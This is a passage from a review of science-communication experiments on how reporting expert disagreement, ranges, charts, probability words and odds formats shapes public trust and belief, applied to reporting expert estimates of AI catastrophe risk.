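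In seven of the 17, the only overall effect was that people either thought the experts were less certain or felt less certain themselves. A reader who learns that experts disagree and concludes that the matter is uncertain has understood the message. The other ten found effects on beliefs, intentions, trust or perceived risk. Many of the samples were small groups of students, and Gustafson and Rice warn that such results often fail to replicate.

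Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) estimated the size of these effects in a newer analysis, *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, which pooled 71 experiments with 62,895 participants. The effects below are in standard deviations, and a negative number means that reported disagreement lowered the outcome.

| Outcome | Effect of reported disagreement | 95% interval |
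|---|---|---|
| How uncertain people think the matter is | 0.41 | 0.26 to 0.56 |
| Attitudes in line with the message | −0.12 | −0.25 to 0.00 |
| Credibility of the message or its source | −0.08 | −0.19 to 0.02 |
| Intention to act on the message | −0.12 | −0.24 to 0.00 |

The first effect is clear, and the other three are small or doubtful. Numerical ranges had a slightly larger negative effect on attitudes than disagreement did, though only three experiments measured this, so disagreement no longer looks uniquely harmful. Guo and colleagues cite recent experiments in which showing people opposing scientific views improved their attitudes or made the source seem more credible, so the earlier finding of no positive effects is out of date.

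Null results are common in this research. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies of various kinds of uncertainty and found no overall effect on trust. Individually, 23 of the 28 found no effect. In an experiment with about 2,200 people, Gustafson and Rice (2019) added phrases such as "although some scientists disagree" to news articles on three subjects. The phrases had small negative effects in the article about climate change, but none in those about labelling genetically modified food or about machinery hazards.

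Surveys can make expert disagreement look more harmful to trust than experiments do. *Conflict among experts in health recommendations and corresponding public trust* links Americans' perception of more conflict among health experts to lower trust in them. But people who already distrust experts may be more likely to notice or remember their disagreements, so a survey like this can't show that the conflict caused the distrust.

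### Changing your mind is different from giving up

Most of these experiments compare people who read a scientific claim with people who read the same claim plus an objection. The objection gives the second group a reason to doubt the claim, so it makes sense for them to believe it a little less. Gustafson and Rice point out that people may form a view by roughly averaging what the experts think, and a dissenter changes the average.

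Hearing that experts disagree can make readers more worried or less worried, because they move towards the dissenter. An expert who disputes that a vaccine is safe makes readers more worried about the vaccine. One who disputes that the climate is in danger may make them less worried. With AI, the direction would depend on what a reader assumed beforehand. Someone who thought no serious scientist feared AI could become more worried on learning that experts disagree, while someone who thought all of them expected catastrophe could become less worried.

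The best-known experiments on policy support have the same limitation. In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) ran two experiments with 3,331 participants in total, varying how much scientists appeared to agree by using figures such as 98%, 80% and 60%. They concluded that even modest dissent undermines public support. But a policy that 80% of experts endorse has weaker expert backing than one that 98% endorse, so lower support isn't necessarily a sign of paralysis.

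The results Gustafson and Rice describe are also more complicated than their paper's title. More agreement among scientists raised support only among participants who already trusted scientists. It lowered support among those with little trust, possibly because near-unanimity made them suspect collusion. If so, a report that admits some dissent might persuade a few distrustful readers but lose some trusting ones.

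The results may not transfer well to AI. When environmental scientists appear to agree almost completely, reports of disagreement could damage their reputation for agreement. AI researchers have no such reputation on the chance of catastrophe, so reporting their disagreement might change very little, because readers already assume it.

### Quoting one expert on each side

Journalists often report a dispute by quoting someone from each side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether this misleads readers even when they are also shown exactly how many experts are on each side.

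For his main test, he took four statements that a panel of leading American economists had voted on. The economists largely agreed on two of them. For example, 93% accepted that a carbon tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. They were split on the other two. For example, 38% agreed that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 36% disagreed, and the rest were uncertain. Each of the 393 participants saw one statement with the exact percentages. Some also read comments from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed.

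The two comments made participants see much less agreement on the statements where economists were nearly unanimous, but made little difference on the divisive statements. Participants who read the comments were also less likely to say that the near-unanimous panels agreed enough to guide government policy. The order of the comments affected answers to this policy question, which averaged 3.25 on a five-point scale when the supporter's comment came first and 2.87 when the opponent's did.

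Koehler also ran three experiments with film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had liked each film and estimated its overall score. Adding quotations from the most positive and most negative reviews made them slightly worse at telling well-reviewed films from those that divided the critics. The effects were 0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations in the first two experiments and 0.59 in the third, where participants had to rate each quotation and so could not skip it. News readers probably pay more attention to a quotation than to a percentage, so the effect may be larger outside the laboratory.

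In the third film experiment, people who read two typical reviews perceived more agreement among the critics than people who saw only the counts. Quoting two moderate experts can therefore also mislead. In AI this would be a serious distortion, because few researchers hold the median view.

These results suggest that pairing a worried AI researcher with an unworried one does little damage in a story about the probability of catastrophe, where opinion really is divided. It's riskier in a story about whether AI safety research deserves more priority, because one quotation from each side could make the 70% majority in favour look like half. (This majority is smaller than those Koehler tested, so the effect might be smaller too.)

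Koehler asked participants what they thought about the experts' agreement and whether it was sufficient for policy, but did not measure support for a particular policy. He also asked for participants' own opinions and let them answer "uncertain", which could have shown whether the quotations made people withhold judgment. But he used these answers mainly to check his other results, and did not report whether more people chose "uncertain" after reading the quotations.

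The psychologists Megan Imundo and David Rapp studied false balance about climate change. Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022) reports that presenting both sides can lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus. According to the university's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, the problem arose regardless of who expressed the contrarian view, but participants gave that view less weight when a statement emphasised the broader consensus.

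Such "weight-of-evidence" statements seem to help but not to solve the problem. Koehler's participants had an exact count, which is the best possible version, and the quotations still distorted their judgment. He suggests testing whether quoting experts in proportion to their numbers helps. For AI, reporters would first have to choose a survey, and the proportions would differ greatly between safety leaders and superforecasters.

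### Conflict aversion

Conflict aversion is the tendency to trust or like sources less when they disagree than when they agree on an equally vague estimate. For example, one AI researcher might put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and another at 50%, or both might say it is somewhere between 2% and 50%. A reader is about equally ignorant in the two cases, but the experts contradict each other only in the first. Experiments on conflict aversion are especially useful here because they keep the range of estimates the same, so people who react badly to the disagreement aren't just reacting to weaker evidence.

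*Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) reports three studies in which people generally preferred sources that were vague but agreed to sources that conflicted, and considered them more credible. But when the sources predicted something unpleasant, preferences were almost evenly split, and when the unpleasant outcome was likely, people tended to prefer the conflicting sources. Perhaps someone facing a probable loss likes having an expert who says it won't happen. People still found conflicting sources less credible when the outcome was bad, so they might not mind conflicting forecasts about AI catastrophe but still think less of the forecasters.

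In *Conflictive Uncertainty*, Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with newer methods. They asked 100 British and American adults to imagine choosing a medicine, a gamble, a share or a pair of headphones. Some participants read that two bloggers each put the chance of a good outcome at 30% to 70%. Others read that one blogger said 30% and the other 70%. The average credibility rating was 41 out of 100 for the agreeing bloggers and 24 for the disagreeing ones.

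To measure how much people liked the uncertain option, Zhu and colleagues offered an alternative with an exact chance of success and adjusted that chance until participants had no preference between the two. The midpoint of the bloggers' estimates was 50% in both groups. Participants treated the vague estimate as about as good as an exact 45% chance, and the conflicting estimates as about as good as 38%, so disagreement lowered the option's value by about seven percentage points more than vagueness alone.

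Readers might not react in the same way to a single news story. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* describes an experiment in which people chose between a small certain payment and a larger uncertain one, and treated conflicting and vague information about the uncertain payment alike. They showed a strong aversion to conflict only when they had to choose directly between a conflicting option and a vague one. This is encouraging, because newspapers don't normally print two versions of a story side by side. However, the participants in Zhu's first experiment also saw only one version each, and they still reacted to the conflict. It is unclear why the results differ.

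Professionals may become more cautious when experts disagree. In *Is imprecise knowledge better than conflicting expertise?* (2011), Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues asked American insurers to price cover for floods, hurricanes and house fires. The insurers charged more when the probability of a loss was uncertain than when it was well specified. For floods and hurricanes, they tended to charge more when experts disagreed than when experts agreed on a vague estimate. For house fires, they charged less when experts disagreed.

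The experiment with insurers is some evidence against the idea that people ignore a catastrophe when experts disagree about it. Other researchers have also found that people's best estimates of future outcomes are more pessimistic when sources conflict, perhaps because it seems prudent to side with the more worrying source. But the insurers had to name a price, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they would rather have waited. Insurers also get paid for taking on a risk, whereas a voter who supports restrictions on AI may have to give something up.

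### Which signs of paralysis the experiments measured

Paralysis could show up as more "don't know" answers, less support for action, opinions that move further apart, or fatalism. The experiments in Gustafson and Rice's review cover some of these outcomes more than others.

| Subject of the disagreement | Participants | Result | Possible sign of paralysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human papillomavirus vaccine | 598 | Less support for making vaccination compulsory | Lower policy support |
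| Link between vaccines and autism | 320 | Weaker intention to act on the message | Less personal action |
| Healthy behaviour | 120 | Weaker intention to act, and less trust in the research | Less personal action |
| Vaccine safety, in blogs | 338 | Supporters became more favourable and opponents less so | Opinions moving apart |
| Cancer research | 880 | More fatalism about preventing cancer | Fatalism |
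| Mammography | 1,474 | Less favourable attitudes and more negative emotions | None directly |
| Nanotechnology | 945 | No effect on beliefs or trust | None found |

The cancer experiment is the most worrying for anyone reporting on AI. If contradictory research makes people think that nothing prevents cancer, contradictory forecasts might make them think that nothing prevents an AI disaster. But people hear about cancer risks all their lives, and those tired of changing advice about food may be fatalistic for reasons that don't apply to AI. Zhu and colleagues cite a survey in which 72% of American adults reported medium to high exposure to conflicting information about nutrition.

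Nagler and colleagues' mammography experiment is one of the larger ones and used a representative sample. It shows that conflicting health news can upset people and put them off a recommendation. But a woman who feels less favourable towards screening because experts dispute its benefits may have decided against it rather than stopped thinking about it.

The table does not include counts of people who declined to give an opinion. The nearest measure in the review is how certain participants felt about their own view. These results are hard to compare across studies because researchers rarely measure uncertainty in the same way. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) identifies 68 measures in 58 studies.

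### Why disagreement puts people off

One explanation is that people think less of experts who disagree. If two experts give different answers, at least one must be wrong, and a reader may doubt both. The best evidence comes from the second experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which 195 people read about the same medicine from two doctors, two politicians, or two people with no stated occupation. Participants were more certain about the medicine, and valued it more, when the sources were doctors than when they were politicians. Because Zhu and colleagues assigned the occupations at random, this difference shows that credibility affects how people respond to uncertain information. In the first experiment, lower credibility statistically accounted for about a third of the effect of disagreement.

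But in the second experiment, 36% of participants considered the disagreeing sources at least as credible as the agreeing ones, and these people tended to be more trusting in general. It isn't clear whether the others doubted the sources' competence or their honesty, because Zhu and colleagues measured credibility with a single question. They chose to do this after people in a pilot study gave very similar answers to questions about different aspects of credibility.

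This explanation seems to conflict with the pooled results, in which disagreement had no clear effect on credibility. But Zhu and colleagues mostly used strangers making contradictory claims about a product, while many of the pooled experiments used scientists in a news article. People may expect scientists to argue. Rabinovich and Morton, whose work Gustafson and Rice review, found that people who see science as a continuing debate responded better to uncertainty about climate change than people who see it as a search for absolute truths.

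Another explanation is that readers choose the expert they like. In the experiment with vaccine blogs, the same mixture of views made supporters more supportive and opponents more opposed. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, likewise found that people's reaction to uncertainty depends on whether the evidence fits what they already believe. But Smithson found no evidence that identifying with one of the sources changed people's preferences or their view of the sources' credibility. Readers presumably need an existing opinion to choose sides this way, so the danger is greater for vaccines than for film reviews. Zhu and colleagues asked for one credibility rating for both sources together, so their experiments can't show whether people trusted one and dismissed the other.

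The third explanation is that people put off judging. Smithson suggests that when two experts contradict each other, you can't form a view without disagreeing with at least one of them, which may be uncomfortable if you know less than either. If they agree on a vague estimate, you can agree with both and only have to live with the uncertainty. This explanation is plausible and the closest of the three to what people usually mean by paralysis, but it has the least evidence. Weaker intentions to act could mean that people are delaying or that they have decided not to act. Participants in the conflict aversion experiments had to keep making choices until they finished, so they had little opportunity to delay.

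### Whether explaining the disagreement helps

If readers think less of experts who disagree, telling them more about the experts might help. Zhu and colleagues tried this in their third experiment, with 240 participants. People first read that two sources with no stated occupation agreed on a vague estimate, then that two such sources disagreed. The sources' average credibility rating fell from 54 to 39. When participants learned afterwards that the disagreeing sources were doctors, the rating rose to 55, and the difference between agreement and disagreement in how much participants valued the medicine also mostly disappeared. For another group, who learned straight away that the disagreeing sources were doctors, the gap between agreement and disagreement was smaller but still present.

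This helps less than it seems to, because it compares doctors who disagree with people who agree but might not be doctors. The second experiment allows a fairer comparison.

| Sources | Credibility when they agree | Credibility when they disagree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 62 | 51 | 11 |
| No stated occupation | 49 | 38 | 11 |
| Politicians | 41 | 26 | 16 |

Being a doctor raised a source's credibility whether or not the sources agreed, and disagreement lowered credibility as much for doctors as for people with no stated occupation. News stories about AI nearly always give the experts' credentials already, so a reminder that they are distinguished professors probably wouldn't add much.

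Credentials help readers more when only one side has them. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which a total of 320 people read a scientist's claim followed by an objection. In all three, participants trusted the scientist more and found the claim more believable when the objector had no relevant expertise. A journalist writing about AI should tell readers if a critic has never worked on the subject. But this won't resolve the main disagreement, because highly qualified researchers are on both sides.

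Explaining the reasons for uncertainty is closer to what a disagreement map does, and early evidence that it helps maintain trust is fairly good. In an experiment on earthquake risk that Gustafson and Rice review, residents of the San Francisco Bay Area trusted scientists more when a risk estimate came with an explanation of its limitations. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues gave 800 people an invented announcement from a health authority that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to heart inflammation. When new evidence overturned this finding, the authority kept more trust if it had stated and explained the uncertainty at the start. This result is relevant to reporting on AI because surveys in that field quickly go out of date.

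In both of those experiments, one source explained its own uncertainty, which is easier than explaining a dispute between two sources. The texts in this research are also usually very short. The median in the experiments that Guo and colleagues pooled was 123 words, which leaves little room to say why experts disagree. Longer texts were associated with slightly more favourable attitudes, but they may also have differed from the shorter ones in other ways.

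A reporter could explain the AI dispute briefly by saying only that the sceptics want evidence of actual dangerous behaviour, while the concerned experts put more trust in theoretical arguments. This explanation might persuade readers that neither side is incompetent. It might also make it easier for them to pick a side, since a reader who distrusts theory would know which experts to quote.

An experiment could show which effect is larger. Two groups would read that one AI researcher puts the risk at 2% and another at 50%, and one of these groups would also read why the two researchers differ. A third group would read that both researchers put the risk between 2% and 50%. The experimenters would need to look for every sign of paralysis, including "don't know" answers.

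## Experiments on ranges, number formats and charts

Researchers have also tested how people react to single numbers, ranges and charts, mostly using official statistics and climate forecasts. Adding a range to a central estimate reduces trust only a little, and less than a vague admission of uncertainty does. But readers make different guesses about which values in a range are likely, and when estimates are as skewed as those of AI researchers, the most natural guesses are far too high.

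### What readers infer from a single number

Few readers treat a single number as exact. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a May 2020 experiment with 2,309 British adults. Some read that about 555 people a day had died of COVID-19 in the past week, and others that about 591 a day would probably die of it in the coming week. Part of each group saw only that figure, with no mention of uncertainty. On a scale from 1 (very certain) to 7 (very uncertain), they rated the past figure 3.72 on average and the forecast 3.99. They thought the forecast was less certain, but the researchers found no difference in how much people trusted past figures and forecasts.

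Someone who reads that "the middle estimate is 5%" therefore probably assumes that the figure is rough, but she can't tell how rough.

### Ranges and vague admissions of uncertainty

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only a central estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, in this case 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third saw the estimate and a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

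| What people saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Central estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Central estimate and vague statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The differences between the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. When the team pooled their first four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on trust in the source. The vague statement lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. The stronger reaction to the vague statement may be sensible, because a range shows how far off the estimate might be, while "somewhat higher or lower" leaves readers to guess.

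In their third experiment, van der Bles and colleagues compared several ways of reporting a fall in unemployment. People who read "by 116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" trusted the number about as much as people who saw no range. People who read "by between 17,000 and 215,000" trusted it less, by about a third of a standard deviation. Putting "an estimated" in front of the figure did not change how much readers trusted it or how uncertain they thought it was. A journalist who wants to convey uncertainty about AI risk would do better to give the median with the range than to give the range alone or rely on the word "estimated".

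The team also tested this on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Readers of an article about the labour market saw one of three versions of its opening figure, and 1,531 of them answered a short survey. Those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the unemployment rate slightly less certain than those who saw only 3.9%, but trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist just as much. People who choose to answer such a survey probably trust statisticians more than most, so this is weaker evidence about suspicious readers.

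Kerr and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people in their seventies who catch COVID-19 need hospital care. A range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on the seven-point scale, and the vague statement lowered it by 0.26. The range had no clear effect on trust in the people who produced the figure. Results for forecasts are less consistent. The team found no loss of trust when they added a range to the forecast of deaths, but they cite another COVID-19 study in which people who saw predicted deaths as a range trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number did.

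Averages may also hide opposite reactions. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies of environmental health risks in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

After reading the 2020 experiments, AI Impacts concluded that it is fine to give the public numerical uncertainty. That seems right for a margin of error. The ranges in these experiments showed how unsure one source was about one figure, but a range from AI Impacts' own surveys, such as "from 0% to 70%", shows how far apart researchers are. A reader who understands this may react as people do to experts who contradict each other.

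### Best and worst cases

Ranges have sometimes increased trust. For *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019), Howe, MacInnis and colleagues showed 1,174 American adults a prediction that the sea would rise about 4 feet over the next century. Some also read that the rise could be as little as 1 foot or as much as 7 feet. High trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points more common in this group than among people who saw only the 4-foot prediction, according to Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019). Adding only the worst case didn't have this benefit.

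Half the participants also read that storm surges could make the effects "worse in unpredictable ways". This sentence eliminated the gain, and the share with high trust was 4.9 percentage points lower than among people who read only the single prediction. The sentence combines an admission of ignorance with news of a further danger, so the experiment can't show which of the two lowered trust.

Howe suggests that scientists could emphasise uncertainty that has predictable bounds and avoid overwhelming the public with uncertainty that nobody can quantify. This advice would be misleading for AI catastrophe. A sea-level range describes how high the water might get, but the range of researchers' answers about AI sets no limit on the true danger, because they could all be wrong in the same direction. An honest report has to include something like the storm-surge sentence, though its writer will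 probably lose some trust as a result.

### Wide ranges look less certain

A wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain the truth, but most people don't consider it more certain. Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues, in *Climate scientists’ wide prediction intervals*, showed people forecasts from two invented teams of scientists. For example, one team predicted a temperature rise of 1.1 to 6.4 degrees, and the other a rise of 2.2 to 5.4 degrees. Across four experiments, 45% of participants treated the narrow range as more certain and 26% the wide one. Most of the others called them equal.

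This result partly reflects a reasonable reading of the word "certain". A team that knows more can usually be more precise, so a narrow range suggests knowledge. But only about 40% chose the wide range even when the researchers asked which forecast was more likely or more certain *to be correct*. Since the wide range includes every temperature in the narrow one, it can't be less likely to be correct. In another experiment, the researchers explained both ways of thinking to 105 students in Oslo, who on average still found it more natural to associate a wide range with uncertainty.

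Participants also took the narrow range as a sign of greater expertise. This could reward overconfidence in public arguments about AI. An expert who puts the risk between 8% and 12% might sound better informed than one who puts it between 1% and 40%, although nobody has the evidence to justify a range as narrow as the first.

The width of a range seems to matter mostly when people have something to compare it with. Van der Bles and colleagues tested unemployment ranges half and twice as wide as the original, but each person saw only one, and width had no clear effect on how uncertain people thought the number was. Participants may not have known whether a margin of 142,000 people was large. Percentages are easier to judge because people know they run from 0 to 100, so readers would probably notice that 0% to 70% is wide even without seeing another range.

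As one remedy, Løhre and colleagues suggest giving a narrow range and a wide range together. For the ten invented experts, a writer could say that the middle half of the estimates run from 1% to 20% and that all of them run from 0% to 80%. The researchers also cite a study in which most people recognised that a wide range with a stated probability of 90% was more certain than a narrow one with 50%, so stating the share of answers in each range should help.

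Forecasters may have a selfish reason to give ranges too. Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010), in *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts*, found that people judging a forecast in hindsight tended to blame the forecaster less and find the source more credible if the forecast had been a range instead of a single number. AI researchers could benefit in the same way from giving ranges on questions whose answers will be known within a few years.

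### Which values inside a range look likely

Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, tested which values in a range people think are most likely. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people saw a range with no other information and chose whether all values were equally likely, the middle values were more likely, or the extremes were more likely. Answers divided fairly evenly between the first two options, and a few people chose the third. Results were similar for ranges of quantities, such as temperatures, and ranges of probabilities.

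Both popular answers would mislead someone reading about AI. In the 2023 survey, the middle 90% of researchers' estimates ran from 0% to 70%. A reader who assumes that the estimates are spread evenly across that range, or clustered symmetrically around its middle, will conclude that half of the researchers said more than 35%. That is seven times the true median of 5%. Other readers may focus on the top of the range. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification* cites studies in which people saw the upper limit as the most reliable estimate, and others in which a range made a risk seem greater than a single number did.

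Dieckmann and colleagues found that adding a best estimate made people more likely to imagine a hump-shaped distribution. This helps only if they put the hump in the right place, which for AI is near the bottom of the range. Being good with numbers may not solve the problem either. In the 2015 studies, people with better number skills tended to imagine a hump, but in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, they were more prone to assume that all values were about equally likely.

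A bare range also leaves room for wishful thinking. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies in which people's motives and worldviews affected which values they thought likely. Differences in numerical skill and reasoning ability didn't explain this. Someone who dislikes regulation might therefore read "0% to 70%" as "probably near zero", and someone who fears AI might read it as "could well be 70%".

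Van der Bles and colleagues found no such bias when they gave people a range for the number of migrants to the UK. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less overall, but the range didn't affect their trust any differently from other people's. The two results are compatible because van der Bles's team asked how much people trusted the number, while the other team asked how they interpreted the range.

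### Charts of the whole distribution

If a chart shows the distribution, readers don't have to guess its shape. In the 2015 studies by Dieckmann and colleagues, simple graphs made people's ideas of the distribution more alike. In the 2017 studies, a graph that made the correct interpretation clear weakened the effect of people's worldviews and, in one instance, eliminated it. This is the best reason for a newspaper to print a chart of researchers' answers, because the readers most likely to misread a range are presumably those who already have strong opinions.

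Charts can confuse people too. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes small focus groups in which women looked at a line graph of how far screening reduces deaths from breast cancer. Showing the uncertainty as a confidence interval confused women in the less educated groups and lowered their trust in the information, but women in the more educated groups generally wanted it included. A chart with one dot for each expert might be easier to understand, because a confidence interval is a technical idea.

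In such a dot plot, readers can count dots instead of judging the height of a curve. The ten invented experts would be ten dots, and readers could see that only one is above 50%. For a survey of more than a thousand people, a designer could draw twenty dots that each stand for 5% of the answers. Readers would have to understand that the dots are experts' opinions, because someone used to weather forecasts might take one dot in ten at 80% to mean a one in ten chance of something happening.

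Skewed data make it hard to choose a scale. On an ordinary scale from 0% to 100%, six of the ten invented experts would be crowded into the first twentieth of the chart, where 0.1% and 2% look almost the same. A logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the probability by ten, would separate them, but it could not show the expert who said 0%. It would also make the gap between 0.1% and 1% look as wide as the gap between 8% and 80%. A sceptic and a worried researcher could honestly prefer different charts.

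Readers can trust a skewed range, at least when it comes with a central estimate. Kerr and colleagues used ranges with a central estimate (17%) much closer to the lower end (10%) than to the upper end (34%), and these did little damage to trust. But the team didn't ask people which values they thought likely, so readers may have trusted the range and still misunderstood it.

### Probability words

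Writers who avoid numbers often use words such as "unlikely" instead. In the IPCC's climate reports, "likely" officially means a probability of at least 66%. *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* describes how David Budescu and colleagues tested whether the public understands such terms. They showed sentences from an IPCC report to people in 24 countries, in 17 languages, and asked what probability the IPCC had in mind. People's answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely".

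*Verbal probabilities* reports a similar pattern for the standard terms used by US intelligence agencies. People gave "almost no chance" a higher probability than the official guidelines specify, and "almost certainly" a lower one. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* shows that official scales also differ from one another. "Likely" covers probabilities up to 90% for NATO and the European Food Safety Authority, but up to 100% for the IPCC.

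Words are particularly poor at describing AI risk because so much of the disagreement is about small probabilities. On NATO's scale, anything below 10% is "highly unlikely". Six of the ten invented experts would get that label, including one who says 0% and two who say 5%. A minister might act on 5% and ignore 0%, but she couldn't tell them apart from the label. If the public interprets every phrase as closer to 50% than intended, a reader could also take "highly unlikely" to mean a higher probability than any of the six experts gave.

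### Hearing from several experts

News stories usually quote more than one expert, and when the experts agree that something is likely, readers more often conclude that it is very likely if the forecasts are in words instead of numbers. Robert Mislavsky and Celia Gaertig ran eight studies with 7,334 people for *Combining Probability Forecasts*. In one of them, participants heard from two financial advisers about whether a share price would rise, and then made their own forecast. When both advisers said a rise was "rather likely", more than 29% of participants concluded that it was more likely than that, according to the business school Chicago Booth. When the advisers gave numbers, slightly more than 10% of participants made a higher forecast than the advisers had.

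The effect also works downwards. *Combining verbal forecasts* (2022) reports that people who heard "rather unlikely" from two advisers moved towards "quite unlikely". Mislavsky and Gaertig tested several explanations and found no strong evidence for any of them. Karl Halvor Teigen and colleagues suggest that words convey a direction as well as an amount. "Likely" draws attention to the event happening, and "unlikely" to its not happening, so a second expert who uses the same word moves the reader further in that direction.

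If they are right, a journalist's choice of words could matter a great deal. Suppose two AI researchers both put the risk of catastrophe at 10%. Reporting that both call it "unlikely" might leave readers less worried than the researchers are, while reporting that both see "a real possibility" might leave readers more worried. Giving both estimates as 10% would probably leave readers' own estimates near 10%.

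Two experts who agree can justify more confidence than one, if each has looked at different evidence. Strueder and Windschitl, in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, tested whether people take this into account. They asked 241 participants to predict the results of doubles tennis matches using forecasts from two scouts. Participants became more confident when each scout had watched a different player than when both scouts had watched both players. This was true whether the forecasts were in numbers or words, though words again led to more extreme predictions overall.

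Earlier researchers had usually found that people ignore whether advisers share evidence, but Strueder and Windschitl made it unusually obvious to participants when advisers did. Newspaper readers don't get such clear signals. Two AI safety researchers who both say "likely" may well have read the same papers and talked to the same colleagues, and a reporter who knows this should mention it when quoting both.

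When experts give different numbers, people mostly average them. A reader who sees one expert at 2% and another at 50% might settle on about 26%, a figure that neither expert believes. If the reporter replaced the second expert with one at 10%, the reader's estimate would fall to 6%. Giving exact numbers avoids the exaggeration that words cause, but the reporter still influences the reader's estimate by choosing whom to quote.

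### Percentages and odds

The largest effect of a number format comes from a survey about human extinction. Alongside its 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 American college graduates to estimate the chance that humanity would die out by 2100. Their median answer was 5%, between those of the tournament's superforecasters (1%) and its experts (6%). Their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%.

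In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample answered instead by filling in the blank in "1 in X". They first saw ten example probabilities, such as a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands on tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president.

| Question | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, after examples | How many times lower |
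|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

One explanation is that percentages push answers up. People mostly see percentages in settings such as elections, where plausible values run from about 5% to 95%. So someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely will look for a number that sounds small, such as 1% or 5%. Few people would think to write 0.0000067%, which is 1 in 15 million as a percentage. If this explanation is right, answers given as odds are closer to what people believe.

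Another explanation is that the examples pushed answers down. Both medians are slightly below the 1 in 10 million chance of a newborn becoming president. Respondents may have found the rarest example and decided that the end of humanity must be rarer still. If so, the second survey's answers mostly reflected the choice of examples, and a list of common events would have produced much higher answers.

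The examples may also have taught people how to use the scale. Someone who has never had to tell 1 in a thousand from 1 in a million may answer more carefully after seeing an example of each. But the examples have known frequencies and extinction doesn't, so knowing how to use the scale wouldn't help anyone place extinction on it correctly.

The surveys can't separate these explanations because the format and the examples changed together. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement proposed a test. One group would answer in percentages after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 0.0003% chance of death by lightning. Another would answer in odds after seeing examples of common events, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. The first group should give lower answers if the examples matter more, and the second group should if the format matters more.

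Whatever the cause, a median that can change by a factor of 750,000 doesn't reflect a firm opinion, so "the public thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction" and "the public thinks there is a 1 in 15 million chance" are both poor headlines.

It is less clear whether experts' answers change this easily. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The superforecasters' answers give this some support. Their median for extinction caused by AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, so they gave very small numbers even when answering in percentages.

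Another commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If asking for odds lowered the experts' answers by a factor of only ten thousand, their 3% for extinction from AI would become about 1 in 330,000. The background material on AI risk may also have anchored the tournament's participants, since it listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. Someone should put the odds question to AI researchers next. Until then, a writer who reports their median should add that they answered in percentages.

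These surveys show how people produce a number, but readers who are given one may react differently. The same commenter thought that "a 0.1% chance of extinction" feels low but "a 1 in a thousand chance" feels high. A list of rare events seems to make people lower their own estimates, but the same list could make researchers' 5% seem higher, because readers would see that it is 15,000 times the chance of dying from lightning.

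### Formats compared

In the table below, a dash means that none of the experiments described so far gives a result for that effect. The last column has the most dashes. Researchers studying number formats have mostly asked people what they understood and whom they trusted, while those studying reports of agreement and disagreement have more often asked about policy.

| Format | Belief | Trust | Policy support |
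|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | Readers assume some uncertainty (Kerr and colleagues) | Standard of comparison for the ranges and vague statement below | – |
| Central estimate with a range | Number usually seems slightly less certain (van der Bles and colleagues) | Little or no change in trust in the source; a gain in the sea-level experiment | – |
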